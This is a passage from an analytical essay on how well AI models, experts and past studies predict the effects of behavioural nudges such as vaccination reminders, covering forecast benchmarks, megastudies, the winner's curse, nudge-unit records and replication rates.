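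Half of Astra's forecasts fell within 0.053 SD of the reported effect, and the average error was 0.098 SD. In a clinic where 40% of patients normally come, those errors are about 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points in attendance.

Vivalt's main measure is the mean squared error, in which a miss of 0.30 SD counts nine times as much as a miss of 0.10 SD. The table gives this error for papers released since May. The first benchmark always predicts zero. The second predicts the average effect found in all the other papers, which gives it a slight advantage over the models because nobody could have known that average in advance.

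| Forecaster | Knowledge or training data ends | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | – | 0.040 |
| Average of the other papers | – | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero and 39% lower than that of predicting the average. These figures understate its accuracy, because no forecaster can predict the random error in a trial's estimate. Suppose a model forecasts 0.10 SD, the true effect is 0.10 SD, and a small trial with a standard error of 0.14 reports 0.24. The forecast was exactly right, but its squared error is 0.02. Where standard errors were available, Vivalt subtracted their squares from the squared errors.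 Astra's error fell to 0.015, against 0.038 for always predicting zero and 0.032 for predicting the average.

The always-zero benchmark is harder to beat for nudges than it was in Vivalt's sample, where the typical effect was fairly large (about 0.20 SD, taking the square root of the always-zero error). If effects are similar to the American nudge units' average of 1.4 points, a forecaster who always predicted no effect would usually be off by less than 2.6 points. Astra may well make smaller errors when effects are small, but its overall median error doesn't show that it can distinguish a nudge with a modest effect from one with none.

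### What a slope of 0.86 means

In the same group of papers, the slope was 0.86 for Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Fable 5 and 0.86 for Astra. If the line passes close to zero, a forecast of 0.20 SD corresponds to an average result of 0.86 × 0.20, or about 0.17 SD. The flu manager, given a forecast of 9,800 extra patients, would get about 8,400 on average, compared with 4,900 if the forecast were exaggerated twofold.

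A slope below 1 doesn't prove that forecasts are too high on average. Suppose two interventions both have a true effect of 0.10 SD, and a model forecasts 0.05 for one and 0.15 for the other. The average forecast is right, even though one is too low and the other too high. Random error in forecasts always flattens the slope like this. The slope of 0.86 may therefore reflect some optimism, some noise, or both, and a high forecast needs much the same correction either way.

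Vivalt weighted every question equally when calculating the slopes, so they depend heavily on three of the 21 papers, which supply 611 of the 862 questions. The registered plans for those three papers included findings from a pilot study, which can help a forecaster get the scale right. For example, the plan for a study of nursing home admissions reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in the pilot. The slope for the remaining 251 questions could be better or worse than 0.86.

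The squared errors are safer to rely on because they give each paper equal weight. Without the three papers, Astra's error is 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero. The claim that Astra forecasts better than simple rules therefore has firmer support than the claim that its forecasts are almost the right size.

### Whether the stated ranges hold

The models also gave a range for each effect, meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is consistent with 80% given the sample size. GPT-5.1's ranges contained it only 65.3% of the time, so they were too narrow.

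Vivalt also found that forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the width helps show which effects are hard to predict. Good coverage alone would not show this, because a model could achieve it by giving the same very wide range for every question. A manager should trust a forecast of five extra points with a range from one to nine more than one with a range from minus ten to twenty, even if both come from the same well-calibrated model.

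The models' ranges describe what a trial will report, which depends partly on who happened to be in it. Someone who sends a reminder to 100,000 people cares about the effect itself, which varies less. The ranges may therefore be wider than necessary for a large programme that otherwise resembles the trial.

### A comparison with averaging past studies

The hopeful view compares models with the literature, but none of this evidence makes that comparison directly. Vivalt provides part of it, using an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes. For each of 47 combinations of a programme and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, Vivalt set aside one paper and predicted its result from a meta-analysis of the rest. The median error was 0.093 SD and the mean squared error 0.095, both much worse than Astra's.

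The two sets contain different studies, however, and effects in the older set tend to be larger. When Vivalt rescaled the older effects to match those in papers released since May, the error of the meta-analyses fell to 0.035, still above Astra's 0.021. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap of this size would occur about 12% of the time. An analyst could also improve on a plain average by accounting for features of each study. To match Astra's accuracy, those features would have to explain about 40% of the real variation between studies, and the best single feature in the older set typically explained about 10%.

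So Astra probably predicts a new trial better than an average of past trials does, but the evidence is suggestive and comes from different programmes. The comparison is also with a careful statistical summary, which would predict better than a manager who reads three abstracts.

### Why the forecasts were less inflated

GPT-4's simulated respondents doubled the effects, while the recent models in Vivalt's test came within about 16% of the right size. The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the gap.

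One is the model, as GPT-4 is several generations older than Astra or Fable 5. Hoq and Weninger's results suggest that the model matters a great deal even within a single method, because GPT-5.2 produced an effect about as large as the human one even though it was simulating people. But that was one experiment, and its worst model was tiny. In Vivalt's study, the oldest model was clearly the least accurate, and the other five were about equally accurate.

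The task also differed. In role-play, GPT-4 never had to estimate the size of an effect. It answered as different people, such as a 45-year-old from Ohio or a retired teacher from Texas, and the researchers calculated the effect from the answers. Anything the model had learned about the usual size of such effects, or about failed replications, had no obvious way to influence the result. A model that forecasts directly can use that knowledge. It can reason, for example, that text messages usually change attendance by a percentage point or two and that this trial looks no different. This may explain how a model trained on an inflated literature can give forecasts without much inflation, since its training text also includes large trials, null results and decades of argument about exaggerated findings.

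The experiments also differed. Ashokkumar and colleagues mostly studied how a piece of text changes an answer given moments later. Vivalt's papers include many outcomes that people can't change so easily, such as test scores, savings and jobs. A model that overestimates how much words influence people would show this most in the first kind of study. But correlations fell when Ashokkumar and colleagues turned to megastudies, so forecasting does not necessarily get easier outside survey experiments.

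The available results can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to run one current model on the same set of trials both ways, simulating the participants and forecasting the effect directly. Until then, a user has reason to prefer a direct forecast from a recent model, without knowing how much of the improvement comes from each change. Readers should also compare the figures with some caution, because "twice as large" and "a slope of 0.86" are not quite the same measurement.

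### Whether the models already knew the results

Economists present their findings at seminars and on their websites long before a paper appears, so a model's training data could include a result that was officially released after training ended. Vivalt searched conference abstracts, slides and press coverage for earlier disclosures, found several, and excluded any paper that had one. The models were also asked to report any results they recognised from training. They reported none for the papers in the sample but some for papers Vivalt had already excluded, so the question could detect leaks. A leaked result might still influence a model's forecast without the model being able to report it.

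The errors in the table are further evidence that leaked results don't explain the models' accuracy. If they did, models with later cutoffs should do much better. Opus 4.6 had training data up to August 2025 and Astra has knowledge up to April 2026, yet their errors on papers released since May are nearly the same, at 0.023 and 0.021. GPT-5.1 also beat both benchmarks, although its knowledge ends in September 2024, before some of these trials would have had any results to leak.

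Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of them, on the assumption that these were the most likely to be contaminated. The models still beat the average-effect benchmark on the remaining papers. Leakage could have improved some forecasts, but it is a weak explanation for the overall result.

### Well-described trials and missing outcomes

Selection is a more serious problem. Vivalt began with 100 candidate records and kept 39 papers, partly because a registration had to contain enough detail to forecast from. Forecasts tended to have smaller errors for trials with longer descriptions, although the pattern varied between models. Careful researchers may also choose outcomes that are easier to predict. The results could therefore overstate how well the models would forecast a typical trial.

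The outcomes were also selected, since only 5,307 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the 39 papers' registrations could be matched to a reported result. Many of the rest presumably concerned subgroups or follow-ups that nobody had reason to report. But if researchers were more likely to report outcomes that showed an effect, the reported effects are too large on average, and so are the forecasts of a model that matches them. Registration and randomisation make this less likely but do not rule it out. Most of the papers were still working papers, so journals had not yet selected among them, but the researchers had already decided that the results were worth writing up.

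Most of Astra's forecasts were close, but a few papers where it was far off account for much of its squared error. That is why its median miss was 0.053 SD while the square root of its mean squared error was 0.146 SD. But the average does not depend heavily on any one paper. When Vivalt left out one paper at a time, Astra's mean squared error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022.

Large effects also provide some of the best evidence in the models' favour. Most effects are small, so a forecaster could score well on this kind of test by predicting something small every time. The four papers released in January make it possible to check for this. Leaving them out lowers the mean squared error of always predicting zero from 0.086 to 0.054, which implies a typical effect of nearly 0.6 SD in those four. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.1's error on them was only about 0.04, compared with 0.34 for always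 predicting zero. So even GPT-5.1, the weakest model in the study, correctly predicted that these interventions would do far more than most.

### Human forecasters

A manager without a model would probably ask a colleague or an expert, so a model's forecasts only need to be better than theirs. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025, revised 2026) analyses 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which have results. More than 4,700 people made these forecasts through the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask others to predict their findings before publication.

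On average, these people overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. GPT-4 showed the same combination when it simulated respondents, so inflated forecasts are not unique to machines. Academics were more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference, so a manager may gain no accuracy by consulting a vaccination specialist instead of a general economist.

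Among people, greater confidence also went with lower accuracy, whereas the models gave wider ranges on the harder questions. These findings are not fully comparable, because a model's ranges vary from question to question, while a person's confidence may mostly reflect temperament. Still, a manager is likely to rely on an adviser's confidence, and the human forecasters' confidence was misleading.

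Averaging people's forecasts makes them much more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), 208 experts predicted the effects of 15 ways of motivating people to work at a task, and the average of their forecasts beat 96% of the individual ones. Averaging repeated forecasts from one model doesn't help in this way, because they are mostly the same. Two runs of Astra on Vivalt's questions correlated at 0.99, and the second was about as accurate as the first. Combining model forecasts with human ones looks more promising. Bickley notes that Ashokkumar and colleagues got better predictions by combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones than from either alone.

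The revised version of DellaVigna and Vivalt shows how to improve human forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records and then shrinking the result (moving it towards a more typical value). The same correction would work on a model's forecasts if its slope were known. But the human forecasts and Astra's concern different projects, so the two papers do not establish which forecaster is better. Vivalt makes a more modest argument for using AI, which is that decision-makers often have no trial to go on, and a model then only has to improve on their own guess.

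### From a registration to a manager's question

The largest weakness in the case for the hopeful view is that Vivalt's questions differ from the ones people ask. Astra had a full description of each study, including its participants, treatments, outcomes and timing. Registrations also commonly include the smallest effect the trial is designed to detect, which gives a forecaster a hint about the effect's likely size. The flu manager types two sentences that leave out how many reminders patients already get, whether the message names a time and place, and who the patients are, so the model has to assume these details.

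Some differences probably matter less. Vivalt ran the models at their highest or near-highest reasoning settings, but lowering the setting by one step changed Astra's error by less than 3%. Rewording the request made no consistent difference, but every version asked for a number and a range. A model that can forecast well may still write "reminders are highly effective" when nobody asks for a figure, much as Zyskind's models described papers wrongly in ordinary answers and then judged them correctly when asked.

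The manager also has to choose an intervention, whereas each question put to Vivalt's models named one. An advisor that considers twenty interventions and recommends the one with the highest forecast will tend to pick one whose effect it has overestimated, for the same reason that journals which print the highest estimates end up with exaggerated ones. With a slope of 0.86, the overestimate would be small, but the same slope may not apply to forecasts made from two sentences.

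Finally, Vivalt switched off web search to prevent leaks, but many advisors have it on. One alternative prompt told the models to consider the relevant literature, and it did not systematically improve their forecasts, so what they recalled from past studies made little difference. Retrieved text could have a stronger influence. One-sided passages swayed most of Koopman and Zuccon's models, and a search for flu reminders may return a page of abstracts reporting effects of eight or nine points. A model that would have forecast two points from memory might then raise its estimate, and the manager would see the citations as a reason to believe it.

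## The view that effects depend on the setting and must be tested there

The first two views assume that a reminder has a single effect, which an AI advisor may or may not state correctly. On the third view, the effect varies with the reminder's wording, who receives it and what the researchers count as success. The flu manager therefore cannot learn the effect on their own patients from an average of past trials or a model's forecast, and has to send the reminder to some patients, withhold it from others and compare the two groups.

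People hold this view in stronger and weaker forms. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, start from the problem of choosing between interventions. Most studies try to show that one idea works, so a policymaker who reads twenty of them still doesn't know which idea would help most with a particular problem. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, start from heterogeneity, the real differences in an intervention's effect between people and places. They argue that researchers who test an intervention on whoever is at hand should expect conflicting results. They recommend recruiting more varied samples and measuring what makes the effect larger or smaller. This could eventually produce general guidance about which people respond, rather than a single number for the effect.

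Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, argues that anyone who borrows an idea from a published trial almost always has to change its wording and delivery, and that any of those changes might change the effect. His main advice is therefore to test the idea in your own domain.

### How a megastudy works

A megastudy tests all its interventions on the same population at the same time, using the same outcome. The organisers find a partner, such as a pharmacy chain, that can record what every participant does. They invite researchers to propose interventions within fixed rules, for example on how many texts each person may get. For a trial of flu reminders at Walmart's pharmacies, the organisers approached about 100 behavioural scientists, received more than 30 designs and chose nine, which contained 22 different messages in total. A computer randomly assigned each customer to one of the messages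 or to a control group that got none.

A megastudy removes the main obstacle to comparing results from separate papers, which is that the people and outcomes differ. If a planning prompt raises gym visits among students and a small payment raises vaccination among pensioners, nobody can tell which intervention is stronger. When results differ between two arms of a megastudy, the cause is either the interventions or chance.

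The design also limits publication bias, because the messages that fail appear in the same paper as the ones that succeed. The partner's records cover everyone, including people who ignored the texts. Researchers also usually register the analysis in advance, so they have less freedom to pick a favourable outcome. But testing many arms carries the same risk of false positives as checking many outcomes, and Duckworth and Milkman recommend a statistical correction for it.

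Researchers have since used the design to study topics other than exercise and vaccines. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (2025) uses it to test brief online programmes for American adults. The paper also describes an earlier megastudy that tested 25 ways of reducing hostility between political parties, with 32,059 American participants.

### Fifty-three ways to get people to the gym

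*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "megastudy" with a trial at an American gym chain. The participants were 61,293 gym members who had signed up for a programme to build better exercise habits. Thirty scientists designed 53 versions of the four-week programme, with different mixes of texts, emails and small rewards. A control group heard nothing more after signing up.

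Control members went to the gym 1.48 times a week. The average programme added about 0.17 visits a week, or one extra visit every six weeks. Twenty-four of the programmes (45%) had a statistically significant effect, adding between 0.14 and 0.40 visits a week. The best one gave a small extra reward to members who came back after missing a planned workout. Only 8% of the programmes still had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

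The 24 successes are weaker evidence for the individual ideas than they seem. As Clearer Thinking, a website on psychology and decision-making, points out, the other programmes all consisted of a baseline package plus something extra. The baseline package beat the control group on its own, so a programme could do the same even if its extra ingredient had no effect.

The arms were also small, averaging a little over 1,000 members each. Collins calculates that a comparison between two arms could reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 visits, but nearly all the effects lay between zero and 0.40. His example is a set of four programmes about social norms. Members who learned that exercise was common and becoming more so made 0.35 extra visits a week, while members who learned only that it was common made slightly fewer visits than the control group. When the message described exercise as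 rare, adding that it was becoming more common went with a smaller effect (0.05 visits, compared with 0.19). Mentioning the rising trend therefore seemed to help in one pair and hurt in the other, and most of these differences could be chance. An AI advisor that retrieved only the first result could recommend that message because its effect looks large.

### Vaccine reminders in three megastudies

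Three vaccination megastudies come closer to the flu manager's problem. The first involved about 47,000 patients of Penn Medicine and Geisinger Health, two American health systems, and compared 19 text reminders. In the control group, 42% got a flu vaccine. The reminders raised this by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the best one raised it by 4.6, but the researchers could not rule out that all 19 worked equally well.

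The Walmart trial was much larger, with 689,693 customers. Boston University, where one of the trial's researchers works, reports an average increase in vaccination of 2.0 percentage points, or 6.8%, which implies that about 29% of the control group got vaccinated. The best intervention sent two texts three days apart and described the vaccine as "waiting for you". Repetition seems to have mattered more than wording. Ten of the 11 most effective interventions sent texts on more than one day, while ten of the 11 least effective sent them on only one day.

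Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, tested eight messages about COVID-19 boosters on 3.66 million customers of CVS, another pharmacy chain. Within 30 days, 5.09% of the control group got a booster at CVS. The messages added 1.05 percentage points on average. The most effective message, which suggested a specific day, time and branch, added 1.20 points, and the least effective added 0.95.

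One of the eight offered a free return trip with Lyft, a ride-hailing company. It added 0.97 percentage points, no more than a plain reminder did. The White House had run a similar scheme with Lyft and Uber in 2021, and nobody evaluated it. The trial doesn't prove that the earlier scheme failed, because everyone in the trial had already got their first vaccinations, and people without transport may be less common in that group.

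### Why the best arm looks too good

The top-performing arm in a megastudy ranks first partly because its intervention is better and partly because of luck, so its measured effect tends to be exaggerated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It works like publication bias, except that the selection happens among the arms of a single, honestly run trial.

Bowen, Green and Simmons (2022), in *Making megastudies more effective*, use simulated coins to show that picking the best result from many treatments can exaggerate its effect. They gave a control coin a 42% chance of heads and 19 treatment coins the same 44.1% chance, then flipped each about 2,365 times, to match the groups in the Penn–Geisinger trial. Over 1,000 simulations, the treatment coin with the most heads appeared to beat the control coin by an average of 4.0 percentage points, almost double the true difference of 2.1. In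 the real trial, the top-performing message beat the control by 4.6 points.

A short calculation gives the same answer. With 2,365 patients in a group and a 44.1% vaccination rate, the standard error of the group's rate is √(0.441 × 0.559 / 2,365), or about 1.0 percentage point. The highest rate among 19 equally effective arms is typically about 1.8 standard errors above their shared average, so that arm will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Having more arms increases this exaggeration, and having more patients per arm reduces it.

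The usual remedy is to shrink each arm's estimate towards the average of all the arms. Bowen and colleagues tried several versions and checked how well each predicted data they had held back. For the Penn–Geisinger trial, the most accurate version moved the estimates 85% of the way to the average. This reduced the best message's estimated effect from 4.6 percentage points to about 2.5. For the flu manager's 100,000 patients, that would mean about 2,500 extra vaccinations instead of 4,600.

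In the gym trial the appropriate shrinkage was about 77%, which would cut the winner's effect from 0.40 extra visits a week to roughly 0.22. Bowen and colleagues used two methods to calculate a margin of error that allowed for how the winner was chosen, and the range from one of them included a small decrease in exercise. The Walmart estimates needed only 7% shrinkage. At CVS, where most arms had nearly half a million people, the best message's effect fell from 1.20 points to 1.18.

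*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several ways to correct the estimated effect of a trial's winning arm and found, in simulated trials, that none was best for every purpose. Picking the arm with the highest average worked well for choosing what to deploy. When the arms' true effects were similar, picking the winner with one part of the data and measuring its effect with another helped predict how it would perform afterwards. When one arm was far better than the rest, the uncorrected estimate predicted this best.

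An AI advisor that quotes the winning message's original estimate can therefore give the manager an exaggerated figure, even though the trial was large and the researchers reported every arm.

### What experts predicted

Organisers of megastudies often ask experts to forecast the results. If experts could do this well, testing everything would be wasteful. The table compares some of the experts' forecasts with the results. The figures for the CVS trial come from Milkman and colleagues, and *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) provides those for the other two trials.

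| Intervention | Forecasters | Typical forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes | 90 behavioural science practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | 0.17 extra visits |
| Walmart flu reminders | 24 academics and graduate students | 4.5 points | about 2 points |
| CVS booster reminders | 163 behavioural scientists | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| CVS reminder with free rides | the same 163 | 6.6 points | 1.0 point |

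Bowen also compared the forecasts for the gym and Walmart trials with a rule that always predicts no effect. The rule had a much smaller squared error in both, even though every message worked in the Walmart trial. He scored each forecaster separately, so averaging their forecasts would have reduced the error but not the optimism.

The Walmart row is uncertain. Collins concludes from the same trial that the scientists underestimated the increase by about 25% and that members of the public got it roughly right. Bowen's estimate of the experts' bias is imprecise, with a 95% range from 0.3 to 5.9 points too high, so a few extreme forecasts may account for much of the disagreement. The gym and CVS results are clearer.

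The experts also struggled to predict which messages would work best. At CVS they expected free rides to beat every other message, and their forecasts correlated with the measured effects at only 0.24. The 199 members of the public expected rides to add 20 points, and the correlation for their forecasts was about zero.

This may be too harsh a test. The messages at CVS differed by a quarter of a point at most, so even a forecaster who understood reminders perfectly would have had little basis for telling them apart. In the gym trial each person forecast only three of the 53 programmes, so, as Collins notes, nobody could compare all four social-norm messages. GPT-4 faced similarly small differences when it predicted megastudies, which might be one reason it did worse on them than on survey experiments.

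The experts' forecasts for CVS were too optimistic but close to the effects found in other trials where many more people were already getting vaccinated. Milkman and colleagues suggest that the experts may have remembered those effects correctly but not allowed for the low starting rate at CVS, where only 5% of the control group got vaccinated. An AI advisor could make the same mistake if it never asked for the starting rate.

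### The full records of two nudge units

Megastudies cover few topics, which their organisers choose, while the records of government nudge units cover many more. DellaVigna and Linos compared journal trials, which averaged 8.7 points, with every trial that two American nudge units ran between 2015 and July 2019, which averaged 1.4. One unit worked with federal agencies, and the other, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, worked mostly with cities.

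DellaVigna and Linos explain how they chose the trials in *RCTs to Scale* (2020), the working paper behind the 2022 article. The units had completed 165 trials, 87% of which had never appeared in an academic paper. DellaVigna and Linos kept the 126 that had random assignment, a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, and did not involve payments or changes to defaults. These trials tested 243 nudges on more than 23 million people, usually through letters or emails. The journal sample, chosen by the same rules from two earlier reviews, had 26 trials, 74 nudges and about 505,000 people.

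The journal trials were much smaller, with a median group of 484 people compared with 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. A journal trial that size could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, while the typical nudge unit trial could detect effects of 0.8 points. There were also signs of selective publication. More than four times as many journal trials had a best result just above the usual significance threshold as just below it, and the nudge units' results showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being published.

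Correcting for selective publication cut the average effect in journals from 8.6 points to 3.2. The working paper concluded that selective publication and small samples could explain the whole gap between journals and nudge units. The 2022 version put their share at about 70% and attributed most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. Both estimates are uncertain because the corrected average has a standard error of 1.9 points and the explanations overlap. Nudges delivered in person tend to have smaller samples and may also work better. Controlling for the type of nudge and trial, but not sample size, also accounted for two thirds of the gap.

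The 1.4 points may understate what behavioural science can do. DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults, which often have larger effects, and averaged over every version tested, although an agency can adopt the best one. They also raise the possibility that journals favour some trials because chance inflated their results and others because the idea was good. This matters for any correction, because only the inflated results should shrink when repeated. The nudge units didn't repeat the journal trials exactly, so the comparison can't separate the two.

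Forecasters expected too much here as well. Their median forecast for the nudge units' average effect was 4 points. People who ran nudges for a living came much closer, with a median of 1.95, perhaps because they had seen more unpublished failures than academics had. But in Bowen's analysis of 14 of these trials, even forecasters who had run more than five nudge trials were 2.2 points too high on average. Bowen used averages, while DellaVigna and Linos used medians, so a few very high forecasts could explain part of the difference.

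### The rival explanation in *Scaling Nudges*

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Nudges* that much of the gap comes from how academics test nudges, rather than from selective publication. Academics tend to test nudges on people who are already fairly willing to act, and to measure the result narrowly. The published effects could therefore be accurate for those people and that measure, but too large for a government programme. In that case, even a good statistical correction for selective publication might not give the manager roughly the right number.

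Across 123 nudge trials, which covered more than 20 million people and included many that DellaVigna and Linos had used, academic trials had effects 5.7 points larger than government ones. The gap fell to 3.0 points after adjusting for how many people acted without a nudge, whether the outcome counted every way of acting, and whether researchers stopped counting within a week. These factors also predicted effect size in a model that corrected for publication bias.

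Nudges had their largest effects where about 30% of the control group acted anyway. Saccardo and colleagues think that a reminder helps people who intend to act but forget, and does little for people who don't want to act. Some of this pattern would appear whether or not motivation matters, because a given effect in standard deviations amounts to fewer percentage points when the starting rate is low.

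The evidence on outcomes is stronger because part of it concerns the same people and the same message. A trial at UCLA Health, a hospital system in California, included 187,134 patients, some of whom received a text reminder to book a COVID-19 vaccination there. After four weeks, the reminder had raised vaccination at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. State records, which include other clinics and pharmacies, showed an increase of 1.0 point after four weeks and 0.5 points after eight, the latter not clearly different from zero. Most of the extra patients vaccinated at UCLA Health would apparently have been vaccinated elsewhere or a little later without the reminder.

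The right number depends on why the manager wants it. A manager ordering doses for the health service's own clinics needs the 2.8, because those patients turn up and need a vaccine. A health ministry deciding whether reminders prevent illness should use the 0.5, perhaps with some credit for earlier protection. The CVS trial recorded only vaccinations at CVS, so its 1.05-point increase may also include people who switched from another pharmacy. Most of that increase remained after 90 days, which makes it less likely that the messages merely brought vaccinations forward.

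Substitution doesn't happen everywhere. Saccardo and colleagues found no sign of it in a later booster trial at UCLA Health, possibly because that trial sent patients to CVS, where most were already going. Three of the six outcomes in their main comparison were not in the registered plan. The 123 trials differ in many ways besides motivation and outcome, and a researcher free to choose among several outcomes may well report a narrow one because it gave the largest effect. In that case, the use of narrow outcomes would be partly a result of selective reporting rather than a competing explanation for large effects.

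Differences in motivation could still explain some conflicts between trials that both look sound. While UCLA Health was finding benefits from text reminders, a large trial in Rhode Island found that similar texts had no effect. The Rhode Island trial took place one to two months after every adult in the state had become eligible, so most participants had already had the chance to get vaccinated and had not taken it. Only 2% of its control group got vaccinated, compared with 31% at UCLA Health. Likewise, among people using a related website, messages describing a government benefit as already belonging to them raised the share who started a claim by up to 8.9 percentage points. In a larger trial of eligible people identified through administrative records, the increase was 0.17 points.

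Researchers who measure what people intend to do also need to measure what they do. In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that asking people to come up with arguments for vaccination raised the share who said they would get vaccinated by 2.7 percentage points. The share who got vaccinated rose by 1.3 points, which could easily have been due to chance. An advisor that relied on surveys of intentions would have reported that the method worked.

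### Whether megastudy results travel

Researchers run megastudies because results from different settings are hard to compare. Collins argues that if the setting matters that much, a megastudy's results shouldn't apply in other settings either. The gym trial concerned members of one chain who had volunteered for a habit programme and earned points to spend at Amazon, and Collins wouldn't apply its results far beyond similar gyms. Duckworth and Milkman generalise more readily, and recommended the winning Walmart message for widespread use.

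The vaccination trials offer a rough check on how well the average effect in one setting predicts the effect in another. The average effect was 0.043 standard deviations (SD) for Penn–Geisinger, 0.044 for Walmart and 0.048 for CVS, even though the control groups' vaccination rates were 42%, 29% and 5%. The nudge units' average effect of 1.4 percentage points, from a starting rate of 17%, is about 0.037 SD. Someone who knew only the first trial's result and the starting rates in the next two could have predicted their average effects quite accurately.

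This counts against the strongest version of the view, at least for text reminders sent to people who already use the service. It also suggests that the flu manager should expect about two extra points, not the five in the earlier example. But the same rule would have predicted an increase of about 0.6 points in Rhode Island, where the texts did nothing. In California's state records, it would have predicted more than two points, and the increase after eight weeks was 0.5. A general estimate seems to work for similar people and outcomes, but it is hard to know in advance whether a new setting is similar enough.

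### When there is no time for a trial

Most decisions can't wait for a megastudy. The flu manager, for example, has to order doses before the autumn, when no trial of this year's reminder can have finished. Megastudies are also expensive and may need tens or hundreds of thousands of participants, as Duckworth and Milkman acknowledge. A technical fault can spoil many experiments at once. At CVS, two planned messages never went out, and the researchers had to drop nearly a million people from the trial. Some policies, such as a carbon tax or a treaty, are hard to assign to people at random.

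One reply is that a local test can be far simpler than a megastudy. The health service was going to text its patients anyway, so it can leave a random 10,000 of the 100,000 without a text and compare vaccination rates at the end of the season. If the reminder raises the rate by two percentage points, this comparison has about a 97% chance of finding a significant effect, with a margin of error of about one point either way. About 200 patients would miss a vaccination they would have had if texted. The result would come too late for this year's order but in time for next year's. Large organisations can run such tests on a much larger scale. *Behavioral nudges prevent loan delinquencies at scale* (Kuan, Blagg and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 13 million people.

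When several messages look promising, Bowen and colleagues recommend adaptive assignment, which assigns more people to the messages doing best as results come in. Fewer people then get a weak message, and the estimate of the leading message's effect becomes more precise.

The reply works less well for small organisations. A clinic with 2,000 patients that texts half of them has only about a 15% chance of detecting a two-point effect. An increase would have to reach about 4.3 points to count as significant, more than double the true effect, so a clinic that trusted only significant results would overestimate the effect, as the journals do. A clinic like this is better off relying on larger trials elsewhere, even if the patients in them differ somewhat from its own. The same goes for decisions that an organisation makes only once.

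Even a manager who can run a trial needs a general estimate to plan it, because the number of patients required depends on the expected effect. DellaVigna and Linos warn that researchers who overestimate the effects of nudges may run trials that are too small. If the manager trusted the journals' average of 8.7 points, about 500 patients per group would seem enough. A trial with the same chance of detecting a two-point effect would need about 9,500 per group.

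## How much of a published effect survives replication?

A manager without a trial of their own has to start from published effects and decide how much to reduce them. The broadest evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. It drew on papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, education, business, political science and sociology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 of these papers.

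Some replication teams ran new experiments, and others tested the same claim on existing data that the original study had not used. They used the original materials when they could get them. Reviewers, including an original author if one agreed, checked each design in advance. The typical replication had 545 participants, compared with 206 in the original.

Of the 164 papers, 49% replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median effect fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10. For two groups of equal size, this is equivalent to a fall from 0.52 SD to 0.20 SD, so about 40% of the effect remained.

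Tyner and colleagues also describe this as an 82% fall in shared variance, which is r squared. An AI advisor could therefore correctly report that effects fell by 58% or by 82%. Weighting every claim equally, instead of every paper, gives a median of 0.24 for the original effects and 0.13 for the replications, so 54% of the original effect size remains. Any figure from 40% to 54% is a fair summary of how much remains in the same data.

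*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 paper, had already found that effects were half as large in replications as in the original studies. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications, which is the replication rate behind the null result gap. SCORE found much the same shrinkage in effects across a far wider range of subjects.

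The 49% has a margin of error of about five percentage points if the outcomes are independent. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) argues that such rates carry much less information than this margin implies. If outcomes were correlated at just 0.10, SCORE's 274 replications would provide as much information about the underlying rate as roughly 10 independent ones, and the margin would be about 30 points. Nobody can estimate the correlation from pass-or-fail results, so the paper shows that the five-point margin depends on assuming independence but doesn't establish that the true margin is wider.

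### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of a successful replication, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The same pair of studies can succeed under one definition and fail under another, as the flu reminder shows. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 SD, but the original trial, with 100 patients in each group, found 0.35 SD. A replication with 500 patients in each group then finds exactly 0.10 SD. The table applies four of the definitions to this pair.

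| Definition of success | SCORE papers that met it | Reminder example |
|---|---|---|
| Original and replication data together show a significant effect | 75% | Success |
| Replication is significant in the same direction | 49% | Failure |
| Replication's estimate lies in the original's 95% confidence interval | 39% | Success |
| Original's estimate lies in the replication's 95% confidence interval | 29% | Failure |

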